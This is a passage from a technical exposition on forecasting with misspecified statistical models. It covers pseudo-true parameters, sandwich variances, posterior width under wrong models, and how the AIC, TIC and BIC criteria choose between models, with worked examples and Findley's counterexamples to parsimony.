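If several values of θ minimise the divergence, the estimate may never converge. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, the truth is N(0, 1), and the model contains normal densities with variance 1 whose means are at least 1 or at most −1. The means −1 and 1 both minimise the divergence, at 0.5 nats. The maximum likelihood estimate is 1 whenever the sample mean is positive and −1 whenever it is negative. As data accumulate, the sample mean keeps changing sign, so the estimate keeps jumping between two quite different forecasts.

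A tie is harmless when two parameter values give the same density, as when an analyst swaps the labels of the two components of a mixture, or when their densities differ only where outcomes never fall. The forecasts can then converge even if the parameter estimate does not. Kleijn and van der Vaart regard their own example as somewhat artificial, and know of no more interesting ones for the large nonparametric models they study.

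Time series do supply realistic cases. Manafi Neyazi (2026), in *Generalized Covariance Estimator under Misspecification*, studies models for speculative bubbles in which each value depends on future shocks as well as past ones. Their approximate likelihoods typically have several peaks. The paper's own estimator, which minimises leftover dependence in the residuals, has a related problem. A model with the wrong split between lags and leads can recover the true residuals unless the analyst restricts its coefficients, so the analyst cannot tell from the fit alone which split is right. The paper's theorem assumes that the pseudo-true value is unique, as most such theorems do.

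If the expected log-likelihood is minus infinity at every θ, there is no θ∗ to converge to. This happens when a normal model is fitted to data with infinite variance. If the data come from a Cauchy distribution, for example, the average of a million observations varies as much as a single observation, so the estimated mean does not converge. An exponential model has the same problem with a series that is occasionally negative, because it gives negative values zero density. Whether the expectation is finite depends on the model as well as the true distribution. The log density of a Student t model falls slowly enough in the tails that its expectation is finite even for Cauchy data.

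White later showed, as Aronowitz and Bartroff report, that even if the process drifts, under suitable conditions the estimate is approximately normal around θ∗ₙ, the pseudo-true value for n observations. The estimate can still be far from the best value for forecasting the next observation. Suppose a series has variance 1 and a mean of 0 for 100 periods and 1 from then on, and the forecaster fits a normal density with a constant mean. After 200 observations θ∗ₙ is 0.5, the average of the means so far. The estimate is close to 0.5, but the next observation has mean 1, so the forecast loses an expected 0.125 nats relative to the true density. By observation 1,000, θ∗ₙ is 0.9 and the loss has fallen to 0.005 nats. If the mean instead rises by 0.01 every period, the gap between θ∗ₙ and the current mean keeps growing, even though the estimate stays close to θ∗ₙ.

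Stationarity alone does not guarantee convergence to the pseudo-true value either. Suppose each observation is the sum of a level M, drawn once from N(0, 1), and independent, mean-zero noise. The series is stationary, and the best constant mean, averaging over possible values of M, is zero. But the sample mean converges to M. The law of large numbers requires the influence of the distant past to fade, and here it does not fade because every observation contains the same M.

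### The sandwich variance

Convergence says nothing about the estimate's error in a sample of 100. The standard approximation uses the slope and curvature of the log-likelihood at θ∗. Suppose for now that the observations are independent and θ is a single number. Let g(t) be the derivative of log f(y(t); θ) with respect to θ, evaluated at θ∗. Statisticians call g(t) the score, but it is not the log score, so "gradient" is less confusing here. Two quantities matter:

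J = minus the expected second derivative of log f at θ∗ (the expected curvature)

K = the variance of g(t) (the score variance)

At the maximum the gradients sum to zero. A first-order expansion of that sum around θ∗ gives

√n (θ̂ − θ∗) ≈ ( g(1) + … + g(n) ) / (√n · J)

where θ̂ is the estimate. Each g(t) has mean zero, because the derivative of L is zero at its maximum. By the central limit theorem the sum divided by √n is approximately normal with variance K, so √n(θ̂ − θ∗) is approximately normal with variance K/J². With several parameters J and K are matrices, and the variance is J⁻¹KJ⁻¹. This is the sandwich variance, which Geyer pictures as a piece of ham, K, between two slices of bread.

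The textbook formula is 1/J, which is the same thing if J = K. To see why a correct model has J = K, start from the fact that a density integrates to one at every θ. Differentiating with respect to θ shows that the integral of g·f is zero. Differentiating again gives

∫ (second derivative of log f) · f + ∫ g² · f = 0

If f is the true density, the integrals are expectations, and the equation becomes −J + K = 0. If the truth is some other density p, the integrals still weight outcomes by f, while J and K weight them by p. The mean of g(t) is zero in both cases, but when the model is wrong, it is zero only because θ∗ is a maximum. No similar argument shows that J equals K.

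The exponential model has log density log λ − λy, so g = 1/λ − y. If the data have mean m and variance v, then λ∗ = 1/m, J = m² and K = v. The sandwich variance is v/m⁴, which is v/m² times the 1/m² given by the model's own formula. Texas A&M University's *Misspecification, the Kullbach Leibler Criterion and model selection* fits this model to data from a Weibull distribution, a more flexible distribution for waiting times. With a Weibull shape of ½, which produces many short waits and a few very long ones, v/m² is 5, and a nominal 95% interval based on the model's formula contains λ∗ only about 62% of the time. With a shape of 2, the waits are more regular and v/m² is 0.27, so the interval is nearly twice as wide as it needs to be.

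White based a test on this equality. If the sample versions of J and K differ by more than chance allows, the model is wrong. But the test can't show that a model is right. In an example from Texas A&M University, an analyst fits a straight line with normal noise to data from a curve with Student t noise, and J equals K even though both assumptions are false.

Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, lists the usual conditions for the sandwich variance: θ∗ is in the interior of the parameter set, J is positive, and K is finite. K can be infinite even when a model's estimates converge. For example, a normal model of data with Student t noise and 3 degrees of freedom has a finite pseudo-true variance, but K for that variance involves the fourth moment, which is infinite. The estimated variance still converges, but more slowly than the theory assumes, and no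 standard error describes its scatter. When the conditions hold, the sandwich variance is also the smallest that an unbiased estimate of θ∗ can have if the true distribution is unknown, so maximum likelihood is efficient in large samples. Geyer advises anyone who doubts the approximation at a given n to simulate.

### Dependent data and model A

In a time series the gradients at different dates may be correlated. The variance of their sum then includes covariances, and K becomes

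K = variance of g(t) + 2 × (covariance of g(t) and g(t−1) + covariance of g(t) and g(t−2) + …)

If the model gives the correct density conditional on the whole past, these covariances are all zero, because g(t) then has mean zero given the past, and the past determines the earlier gradients. If the model is wrong, the covariances may not be zero.

Model A shows what the covariances can do. Its pseudo-true coefficient is 0.714, its error variance is 1.099, and the variance of the series is 2.244. With u(t) for the forecast error y(t) − 0.714 y(t−1), the gradient for the coefficient is

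g(t) = u(t) · y(t−1) / 1.099

The expected curvature is J = 2.244/1.099 = 2.042, so the model's own formula gives 1/J = 0.490 for n times the variance of the estimated coefficient. The variance of g(t) at a single date is also 2.042, because u(t) and y(t−1) are jointly normal and uncorrelated, and therefore independent. A sandwich that ignores the covariances of g(t) between dates therefore also gives 0.490. Because of joint normality, each of these covariances is a sum of two products of ordinary autocovariances. Doubling the covariances and dividing by J² gives their contributions to n times the variance.

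| Gap between dates | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| 1 | −0.006 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.705 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0.803 |
| 6 or more | 0.106 | 0.910 |

The correct value is 0.910, which matches the result from Maurice Bartlett's 1946 formula for the variance of a sample autocorrelation. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.095, compared with 0.070 from the model's formula. A nominal 95% interval based on the model's formula contains 0.714 only about 85% of the time. Likelihood-ratio tests are equally inaccurate. Work from Texas A&M University shows that, with independent data and one parameter, the usual test statistic behaves like K/J times a chi-squared variable instead of a plain one. With the covariances included in K, the ratio for model A is 1.86, so a test at the 5% level rejects the pseudo-true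 coefficient about 15% of the time.

Model A passes the single-date comparison of J and K because it is the correct density for a forecaster who knows only y(t−1). Its error, ignoring y(t−2), shows up only when gradients are compared across dates. At a gap of one date, the negative correlation between neighbouring forecast errors almost exactly cancels the other part of the covariance between gradients, so an analyst who checked only neighbouring gradients would see almost no sign of the error.

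This omission is common. The variance estimator in *The Three-Dimensional Decomposition of Volatility Memory* averages each date's squared gradient and leaves out the covariances between dates, so for model A it would approach 0.490. Econometricians often use the estimator that Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed in 1987, which adds the sample covariances with weights that decline as the gap between dates grows. With four lags, a common choice for 100 observations, those weights would give about 0.617 for model A even if the analyst knew every covariance exactly, still well short of 0.910. More lags would reduce the shortfall but make the estimate noisier.

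### Where the posterior settles

A Bayesian forecaster multiplies a prior distribution over θ by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. If no θ is true, the meaning of these probabilities is unclear, but they still concentrate near θ∗, because over n observations the log-likelihood at θ falls short of the log-likelihood at θ∗ by about n times the difference in their divergences. In model A, the divergences for coefficients 0.5 and 0.714 differ by 0.045 nats per observation when each coefficient has its best error variance. The likelihood ratio in favour of 0.714 is therefore typically nearly 90 to 1 after 100 observations and about 690,000 to 1 after 300, so any reasonable prior soon becomes irrelevant.

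According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk showed in 1966 that, with independent observations, the posterior concentrates on the set of parameter values that minimise the KL divergence. If the set is a single point, θ∗, the posterior collapses onto it. Olaf Bunke and Xavier Milhaud showed in 1998 that, in that case, Bayesian point estimates such as the posterior mean also converge to θ∗.

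Berk's result allows the posterior to put nearly all its probability on one of several tied minimisers. Suppose the prior in Kleijn and van der Vaart's example gives probability ½ to each of the means −1 and 1. The log posterior odds of 1 against −1 are then twice the sum of the observations, and after 100 observations they have a standard deviation of 20. The chance that the posterior gives one of the two means more than 99% probability is therefore about 82%, although neither mean is better than the other.

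Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and found how fast the posterior concentrates. They assume that the smallest divergence is finite and impose two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to densities whose divergence is close to the minimum. The model must also not contain too great a variety of densities, because some may then fit the sample well by luck. With a fixed number of parameters and a well-behaved likelihood, the posterior concentrates at the usual rate of 1/√n. They also show that in a regression with an unknown curve, a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normal errors can still recover the true curve, much as least squares does.

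The proof requires both conditions in some form. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives an example in which the prior assigns positive probability to densities with nearly the smallest divergence but none to densities that resemble the minimiser, so the posterior cannot concentrate near the minimiser. In another example, the prior covers both kinds of density, and the posterior still fails to concentrate.

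The theory is simplest when the model is closed under mixing, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its densities. Data then cannot distinguish between two minimisers, and the average of f(y; θ)/f(y; θ∗) under the truth cannot exceed one, by the same argument that favoured pooling models A and B. Ordinary parametric families are not closed under mixing. In the example with means −1 and 1, the average ratio of one density to the other is e², or about 7.4, so an even mixture of the two would forecast much better than either. Bochkina describes simulations in which, for this kind of reason, the posterior stayed spread over several densities instead of concentrating at θ∗. The average of those densities was closer to the truth than any one of them. This is mainly a danger for rich models. In a small model with a unique minimiser, the posterior does concentrate, and the forecaster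 misses any gain from mixing.

Most of these theorems assume independent observations, which is a problem for forecasters. Ramamoorthi and colleagues credit Shalizi (2009) with treating more general data, and they give a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but not identically distributed.

### Why the posterior has the wrong width

Near its peak, the log-likelihood is approximately a downward parabola with curvature nJ. In a large sample the posterior is therefore close to a normal density with variance 1/(nJ), centred on the maximum likelihood estimate. The estimate varies from sample to sample with variance K/(nJ²). If the model is correct, the two variances are equal, and a 95% credible interval, which contains 95% of the posterior probability, also contains the true value in about 95% of samples. Bochkina credits Kleijn and van der Vaart with the first proof that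 the posterior variance is still 1/(nJ), and so does not depend on K, when the model is wrong.

For model A, credible intervals for the coefficient thus have the same 85% coverage as the model's confidence intervals. Coverage can be much lower. In an example from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), 95% credible intervals are expected to cover θ∗ about 56% of the time in large samples, which implies that K is more than six times J. In the paper's simulation, they covered it 55% of the time. Intervals from an alternative posterior, built so that its variance matches the sampling variance of its own estimator, covered it 92% of the time.

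Credible intervals are not designed to guarantee coverage in repeated samples, but this is a weaker defence of them when the model is wrong, because the posterior is then conditional on an assumption that the analyst does not believe. Ulrich Müller also showed in 2013 that, in large samples, decisions based on a normal posterior with the sandwich variance have a lower average loss than those based on the original posterior.

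For one-step forecasts, the wrong width often matters little. With 100 observations, uncertainty about model A's coefficient adds on average about 0.011 to the forecast variance with the posterior and 0.020 with the sandwich. The error variance is 1.099, so the two forecast densities are nearly identical. The width matters much more for conclusions about the coefficient itself.

### Repairing the width

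A simple repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below one before combining it with the prior, which widens the posterior. The posterior variance becomes 1/(nwJ), so with one parameter, w = J/K gives the right width. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that with several parameters, a single w cannot in general be right for all of them. Even in model A, the coefficient needs w = 0.54 but the error variance needs w = 0.83, because correlation across dates inflates the sampling variance of the error-variance estimate by only 20%.

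*Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) adjusts the posterior after simulation by shifting and rescaling the draws of θ so that their centre and covariance match those of the estimate's sampling distribution. With one parameter, the rescaling multiplies each draw's distance from the centre by the ratio of the sandwich standard error to the posterior standard deviation. Because this removes the posterior's original width, the resulting intervals have the right large-sample coverage for any fixed w within a broad range. To a first approximation they are the same as ordinary sandwich intervals, so the main benefit is the convenience of having draws to use in later calculations. The method assumes a fixed number of parameters and a good estimate of K.

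Another approach gets the extra width from resampling. In a method called BayesBag, the analyst draws many bootstrap data sets, each a random sample with replacement from the original observations, computes a posterior for each, and averages the posteriors. If each bootstrap data set has c times as many observations as the original, n times the variance of the averaged posterior approaches

( 1/J + K/J² ) / c

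The first term is the variance within each posterior, and the second is due to how much the posteriors' centres vary between data sets. With c = 1 the total variance is always too large, by a factor of two if the model is correct. With one parameter, the right choice is c = 1 + J/K, which gives exactly the sandwich variance. For the exponential model and Weibull data with K/J = 5, this is c = 1.2.

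BayesBag is slow because the analyst may have to run a long simulation for every bootstrap data set. In *Variational bagging*, Fan, Ohn and colleagues (2025) replace each posterior with a quick approximation that treats the parameters as independent. This approximation misses all correlation between parameters and usually makes the posterior too narrow. Fan and colleagues prove that averaging over bootstrap data sets restores the correlations, because the centres of the approximate posteriors still vary together from one bootstrap data set to the next. With c = 1 the covariances between parameters are correct, but the individual variances need a correction or a different c.

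Their theorem and the resampling both require independent observations. If a forecaster resampled single dates from the two-lag series, each with its own lagged value, n times the variance of the centres for model A would be 0.490 instead of 0.910, because the resampling destroys the covariances across dates. Resampling long blocks of consecutive dates would keep most of these covariances, but the forecaster would have to choose a block length, which is much the same problem as choosing the number of lags for the Newey-West estimator.

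Dependence is easier to handle when it stays within known groups. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) treats experiments that randomise whole clinics or schools, and corrects the posterior variance for sampling variability that a wrong outcome model leaves out. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) keeps the original posterior and computes a separate standard error from its draws by measuring how much each observation influences the result. A time series is usually a single group with no natural breaks, so a forecaster using either idea still has to decide how far apart two dates must be before treating their gradients as unrelated.

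## Theorems on choosing one model: AIC, TIC, BIC and ties

A forecaster who has fitted several wrong models can compare their maximised log-likelihoods, but these overstate how well the models will forecast new data. An information criterion adds a penalty for estimated parameters to minus twice the maximised log-likelihood, and the forecaster picks the model with the smallest total. The three best-known criteria, AIC, TIC and BIC, use different penalties. How much the penalty matters depends on what the forecaster wants from the chosen model and on whether the best candidates are tied.

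### Two targets

The divergence at the pseudo-true parameter, D(θ∗), measures how good a model could be with unlimited data. The expected divergence of the fitted model, E D(θ̂), measures how good it will be on average when the forecaster has to estimate θ from n observations. The second is larger because θ̂ differs from θ∗. With one parameter, the difference is about K/(2nJ), where J is the expected curvature and K the score variance from the sandwich formula. Lv and Liu (2010) build part of their theory on this difference in *Model selection principles in misspecified models*.

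The two targets can favour different models. Suppose y = 0.05x + e, where x and e are independent with N(0, 1) distributions, and the forecaster can include x or leave it out. Leaving it out adds 0.00125 nats per observation to the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence, while estimating its coefficient from n observations adds 1/(2n) nats. The wrong model therefore gives better forecasts on average only when n is below about 400. With 100 observations, a forecaster should leave x out, even though including it gives the smaller D(θ∗) at any sample size.

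AIC and TIC are meant to select the model with the smallest expected divergence after fitting. BIC is derived differently, but in large samples it often selects the model with the smallest D(θ∗).

### The optimism of the maximised log-likelihood

As before, let Lₙ(θ) be the average log score on the n observations in hand and L(θ) its expected value. The forecaster wants n·L(θ̂), the expected total score of the fitted model on a new series of the same length from the same process, but can compute only n·Lₙ(θ̂). The average amount by which n·Lₙ(θ̂) exceeds n·L(θ̂) is the optimism. Deriving it for one parameter takes four steps.

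1. The slope of Lₙ is zero at θ̂, so a second-order expansion gives n·Lₙ(θ̂) − n·Lₙ(θ∗) ≈ ½nJ(θ̂ − θ∗)². The estimate fits the old data better than θ∗ does by this amount.
2. Because θ∗ does not depend on the sample, the expected value of n·Lₙ(θ∗) is exactly n·L(θ∗).
3. The slope of L is zero at θ∗, so n·L(θ∗) − n·L(θ̂) ≈ ½nJ(θ̂ − θ∗)². The estimate fits fresh data worse than θ∗ does by the same amount.
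4. The expected value of n(θ̂ − θ∗)² is approximately the sandwich variance K/J², so the amounts in steps 1 and 3 each average K/(2J), and the optimism is K/J.

With several parameters, J and K are matrices and the optimism is the trace of J⁻¹K, the sum of its diagonal entries. Kei Takeuchi used this in 1976 to define what is now called the Takeuchi information criterion:

TIC = −2n·Lₙ(θ̂) + 2 × trace(J⁻¹K)

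If the model is correct, J equals K, J⁻¹K is the identity matrix, and its trace is the number of parameters, k. That gives the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = −2n·Lₙ(θ̂) + 2k

The optimism and AIC's correction for it can differ a lot. For an exponential model fitted to Weibull data with K/J = 5, the optimism is 5 nats, but AIC corrects for only 1.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, point out a gap in step 4 of the standard proofs. √n(θ̂ − θ∗) can approach a normal distribution without its expected square approaching that distribution's variance, because very rare but enormous errors can dominate the average. They close the gap by requiring, among other conditions, that the fourth moment of √n(θ̂ − θ∗) stay bounded. Their proof also covers dependent data.

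The theorem is about averages over samples, so the criterion can be far from the quantity it estimates in any one sample. The theorem also concerns predicting a new, independent series, whereas most forecasters continue the series they already have. Forecasts several steps ahead need a different penalty, such as the one in the misspecification-resistant criterion.

### When the parameter count misleads

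The two-lag example shows how much the trace can differ from the parameter count. Every model in the table estimates an error variance, and for the wrong models K includes the covariances across dates.

| Model | Parameters | Trace of J⁻¹K | D(θ∗) | Expected divergence as fitted, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both lags (correct) | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.015 |
| A: lag 1 only | 2 | 3.1 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
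| B: lag 2 only | 2 | 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.138 |
| No lags | 1 | 5.1 | 0.404 | 0.429 |

Estimation adds the most divergence to the model with the fewest parameters. Its only parameter is the variance of the series, and neighbouring values are so alike that 100 of them give only about as much information about the variance as 20 independent ones. Dropping the second lag from the correct model removes a parameter but does not reduce the divergence added by estimation. AIC's penalties are therefore in the wrong order here, but the divergences at θ∗ differ so much that the ranking of the models doesn't change.

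TIC would get the penalties right if the analyst knew J and K, but they have to be estimated. An estimate of K that ignores covariances across dates gives model A a trace of about 2, so TIC gives it about the same penalty as AIC. Lv and Liu call the estimation nontrivial even for independent data. They estimate the trace by resampling residuals from a large model, because residuals from a small wrong model are biased. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't require J or K. It scores each observation with the model fitted to all the others. Mervyn Stone showed in 1977 that with log scores this leads to the same trace. But for a time series, leaving out one date at a time has the same weakness as ignoring the covariances across dates.

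AIC's penalty is often wrong, but unlike TIC's, it has no sampling error. AIC may well be the better choice when the series is short and the model is only mildly misspecified.

Some newer criteria also rely on at least one candidate being right. Kusano and Uchida (2025), in *Akaike-Type Information Criterion of SEM for Jump-Diffusion Processes*, derive a criterion for models of hidden factors behind processes that sometimes jump. They first assume that every candidate can reproduce the true covariance matrix, then allow some, but not all, to be wrong.

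### What BIC approximates

The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, has a penalty that grows with the sample:

BIC = −2n·Lₙ(θ̂) + k log n

BIC approximates minus twice the log marginal likelihood, where the marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. With one parameter, the likelihood near its peak looks like a normal curve in θ with standard deviation 1/√(nJ). The average over the prior is therefore roughly the height of the peak, times the prior density there, times √(2π/(nJ)). Taking logs gives n·Lₙ(θ̂) − ½ log n plus terms that do not grow with n. Each further parameter subtracts another ½ log n.

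Hong and Preston (2008), in *Bayesian Averaging, Prediction and Nonnested Model Selection*, prove that the BIC approximation holds for wrong models as well as correct ones, and even when the likelihood is not smooth. The error approaches a nonzero constant that depends on the prior density at θ∗ and on J, so BIC can differ noticeably from the exact Bayesian answer when the models' scores are close.

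Lv and Liu interpret the marginal likelihood without assuming a true model. If all candidates have equal prior probabilities, the one with the highest expected log marginal likelihood is the one whose prior-averaged density for the whole data set has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. By the product rule for joint densities, the log marginal likelihood is also the total log score of a Bayesian who starts with only the prior and forecasts each observation in turn, updating after each one.

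With independent data, a Bayesian forecast based on t observations loses about 1/(2t) nats per parameter to estimation error. These losses add up to about ½ log n over the sample, which explains the log n in BIC's penalty. BIC therefore penalizes each model for the poor forecasts it would have made early on, when it had little data, whereas AIC penalizes only the error that remains in the final estimate. A forecaster who is about to use the fitted model has no obvious reason to care about the early forecasts.

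### New criteria for wrong models

Lv and Liu kept more terms in the expansion of the marginal likelihood and obtained two versions of BIC for wrong models. One of them also gives lower prior probability to models with a large estimation cost:

−2n·Lₙ(θ̂) + k log n + trace(J⁻¹K) − log det(J⁻¹K)

Apart from a constant k, the last two terms equal twice the KL divergence between mean-zero normal distributions with covariances K and J. They therefore penalise a model directly for failing White's equality. Neither term grows with n, so in large samples the criterion selects the same model as BIC unless the models are nearly tied.

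In *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*, Li, Wu and colleagues compare the plug-in density, which uses a single estimate of θ, with two densities that average over θ. One averages over the ordinary posterior, and the other over a normal posterior with the sandwich variance. They derive a criterion for each density. The added penalties for one parameter follow from their formulas.

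| K/J | Plug-in (as in TIC) | Ordinary posterior | Sandwich posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in a correct model) | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 10.00 | 5.69 | 3.46 |
| 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

All three criteria start from nearly the same maximised log-likelihood, so a lower penalty means a better expected score. In large samples, the sandwich posterior never does worse than the ordinary one. It can do worse than the plug-in density, as the last row shows, when the model-based uncertainty in the estimates is too large. Li and colleagues expect that to be uncommon because robust standard errors are usually larger than ordinary ones. The gains apply to a joint forecast of a new data set as long as the old one. Averaging over θ changes a single forecast much less, as model A's forecast variance showed.

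The paper applies the criteria to data on whether 753 married American women had jobs, using two standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, probit and logit. AIC slightly favours logit (921.27 to 921.39), while TIC favours probit (948.97 to 950.72). Both models have 8 parameters, but the TIC values imply traces of about 22 and 23, which is suspicious. For independent yes-or-no outcomes, J equals K whenever the predicted probabilities are right, so traces this large would mean that both models are badly wrong. But the paper's estimate of K adds covariances between neighbouring records, as for a time series. Because the women are separate observations, this makes the penalty depend on the order of the records in the file, which may be why AIC and TIC disagree.

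The sandwich criterion also favours probit by about 0.1 under vague priors, and logit by 0.03 under a tighter prior. These margins are too small to justify choosing either model. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (2025) extends this family of criteria to variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a quick approximation when the data set is large.

### A unique best model

If one candidate is strictly closest to the truth, the exact penalty hardly matters with enough data. Let c(n) be the penalty per parameter, which is 2 for AIC and log n for BIC. Sin and White (1996), in *Information criteria for selecting possibly misspecified parametric models*, studied how fast c(n) may or must grow when every candidate may be wrong. Hong and Preston credit them with the rate conditions and extend the results to less regular models.

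Split each maximised log-likelihood into n·L(θ∗), the random deviation of n·Lₙ(θ∗) from it, and the gain from estimating θ. The first part grows like n, the second fluctuates like √n and the third stays bounded. The criterion for a model with gap Δ therefore exceeds the best model's by

2nΔ + (fluctuations of order √n) + c(n) × (difference in parameter counts)

If c(n) grows more slowly than n, the first term eventually dominates, and the criterion selects the best model with probability approaching one. AIC and BIC both meet this condition, as does using no penalty. *Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Non-nested Model Selection* (2026) recommends using no penalty for non-nested families when one of them is correct, on the grounds that a penalty is unfair to families with more parameters. The large-sample argument is sound, but in a small sample the maximised log-likelihood is biased towards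 whichever model has the larger optimism.

The criteria can need many observations to select the closer model reliably. Models A and B have two parameters each, so AIC and BIC both select the one with the higher likelihood. After 100 observations, A's log-likelihood exceeds B's by 7.4 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, calculated from the autocovariances. Both criteria therefore select A about 89% of the time, rising to 99% with 400 observations. The traces of the two models differ by only 0.2, so replacing AIC with TIC would make almost no difference to this choice.

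Vuong's test checks whether such a lead could be due to chance. It divides the lead by its estimated standard deviation and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. At 100 observations, a 5% test that used the correct standard deviation would reject equality between A and B only about 23% of the time. A criterion selects a model even when the evidence is this weak, and the selection doesn't show how weak the evidence is.

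### Identical ties

An identical tie usually arises when two models are nested and the larger one has a redundant parameter. The two best densities are the same, so the terms of order n and √n in the log-likelihood difference cancel exactly. Only the gains from estimation remain, so the difference stays bounded as n grows. Any c(n) that grows without limit eventually exceeds it, and the criterion selects the smaller model with probability approaching one.

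AIC's penalty does not grow with the sample size. If J equals K and one parameter is redundant, twice the log-likelihood difference has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. AIC keeps the parameter when this exceeds 2, which happens with probability 0.157 at any large sample size.

The probability changes when J and K differ. Suppose the data are Weibull with mean 1 and K/J = 5, and we compare an exponential model whose rate is fixed at 1 with one that estimates it. The pseudo-true rate is 1, so estimating it is unnecessary. Twice the log-likelihood difference is now 5 times a chi-squared variable, so AIC selects the larger model about 53% of the time. TIC with the correct K would bring this back to 15.7%. At 1,000 observations, BIC selects the larger model 24% of the time, compared with 0.9% if J equalled K. BIC's error rate still goes to zero as the sample grows, but very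 slowly.

These results concern the probability of a mistake at one large n. An analyst who rechecks the criterion after every new observation may want a guarantee that the mistakes eventually stop. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) proves such a guarantee for choosing the number of hidden factors behind a set of variables, even if no number is correct. The extra penalty on a larger model that fits only as well as a smaller one must grow faster than log log n, and all penalties must grow more slowly than n. BIC satisfies both conditions.

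### Distinct ties

In a distinct tie, the best densities differ, so the models score differently on each observation, but these differences average zero. The typical size of their sum therefore grows like √n. Vuong showed that the log-likelihood difference divided by √n is approximately normal with mean zero.

BIC's penalty is too small to matter against fluctuations of this size. A and B tie if both coefficients in the two-lag example are changed to 0.4. If B also has a redundant third parameter, the coefficient on a column of random numbers, its BIC penalty exceeds A's by ½ log n, while the log-likelihood difference has a standard deviation of about 0.67√n nats.

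| Observations | Standard deviation of the difference (nats) | BIC's extra charge (nats) | Chance that BIC selects the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 2.3 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 67 | 4.6 | 52% |

As the sample size n grows, BIC becomes less likely to select the smaller model, and its probability of doing so approaches one half. The same limit holds for AIC. For a criterion to select the smaller model reliably, its penalty c(n) must grow faster than √n but more slowly than n. Hong and Preston suggest a penalty of order √n log n.

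When there is no tie, such a large penalty means that far more data is needed to select the better model. Suppose the forecaster has to choose between model A and the correct two-lag model in the original example, where A's gap is 0.047 nats. On average, the extra fit from the second lag exceeds AIC's penalty after about 21 observations and BIC's after about 40. With c(n) = √n log n, it takes about 9,400 observations, or more than 2,000 years of quarterly data.

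It isn't clear that reliably choosing the simpler model is worth this drawback. Hong and Preston acknowledge that an analyst may be content to find any one of the best models, and that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity when models are not nested. Choosing at random between distinct models with equal divergences does not increase D(θ∗), and a pool of the two would have a lower divergence than either.

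Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, concludes from these cases that AIC and BIC can keep disagreeing in large samples only when the tied models have the same best density. If one model is uniquely best, both criteria select it in large samples. If the tied models have different best densities, the same random fluctuation in the likelihood determines both selections. The long argument over which penalty is right is therefore mostly about redundant parameters.

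### Findley's counterexamples to parsimony

Findley gave two examples in which choosing the smaller model in an identical tie makes the forecasts worse, even though both models have the same best density and the smaller one has fewer parameters to estimate.

In the first, the models are nested. Each observation is a small mean that fades over time plus standard normal noise:

y(t) = a/(2√t) + e(t), with a greater than 1

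One model fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates a constant mean. Both are wrong, and their fitted densities both approach N(0, 1) because the true mean shrinks to zero. The larger model still predicts better. Over an independent replicate of the n observations, allowing for a constant mean reduces the total squared error by a², and estimating that mean adds back 1, for a net reduction of a² − 1.

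The log-likelihood difference still stays bounded, so BIC selects the zero-mean model with probability approaching one. AIC selects the better model with a probability that depends on a. Findley's formula gives 0.35 at a = 1 (the paper prints 0.45) and 0.72 at a = 2. At a = 0, where the true mean is zero, it gives the usual 0.157.

The second example has a stationary series and two models that are not nested. Each value depends on the six before it, but the coefficients make y(t) uncorrelated with y(t−1), y(t−2) and y(t−3). One model uses only lag 2 and the other uses lags 1 and 3. All the pseudo-true coefficients are zero, so the best density in both models is the one with no lags. The forecaster does not know this and estimates the coefficients.

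In Findley's main case, the variances of these estimates, multiplied by n, are 2.9 for lag 1, 26.3 for lag 2 and 2.4 for lag 3. For independent data, each would be 1. The lag-2 value is so large because y(t) has a correlation of 0.8 with y(t−4). The lag-2 estimate depends on the product y(t)·y(t−2), which therefore has a correlation of 0.8 with the same product two dates earlier, so its errors accumulate instead of averaging out.

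On an independent replicate, estimating useless coefficients adds squared error equal to the sum of these variances. This is 26.3 for the one-lag model and 5.3 for the two-lag model, so the one-lag model predicts worse by 21.0 despite having fewer parameters. The one-lag model's spurious coefficient also improves the fit to the original data by 21.0 more on average, as steps 1 and 3 of the optimism derivation imply. BIC selects the one-lag model with probability approaching one, and AIC selects the better two-lag model with probability 0.17.

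TIC would do much better if the analyst knew K. Its penalties would differ by 42 in favour of the two-lag model, and in large samples it would select that model at least 79% of the time. AIC fails because it uses the number of parameters to measure the loss from estimation, which is right only when J equals K. A TIC whose estimate of K ignored covariances across dates would fail in the same way.

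Findley checked how unusual the example is by drawing 1,000 random processes with the same zero correlations. In 577 of them, at least one of the three lags had a larger estimation variance than the other two combined. That rate is high, but any of the three lags could meet the condition, and few real series have exactly zero correlation at the first three lags. The losses are also totals over a replicate of 1,000 observations. For a series with variance 1, a total of 21.0 is 0.021 per forecast, or about 0.01 nats. The examples refute the general claim that parsimony improves prediction, but they don't show that BIC forecasts badly in ordinary use. Findley suggests that if BIC does work well in practice, the reason must be something other than its ability to find the smallest correct model.

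### Mixtures and near ties

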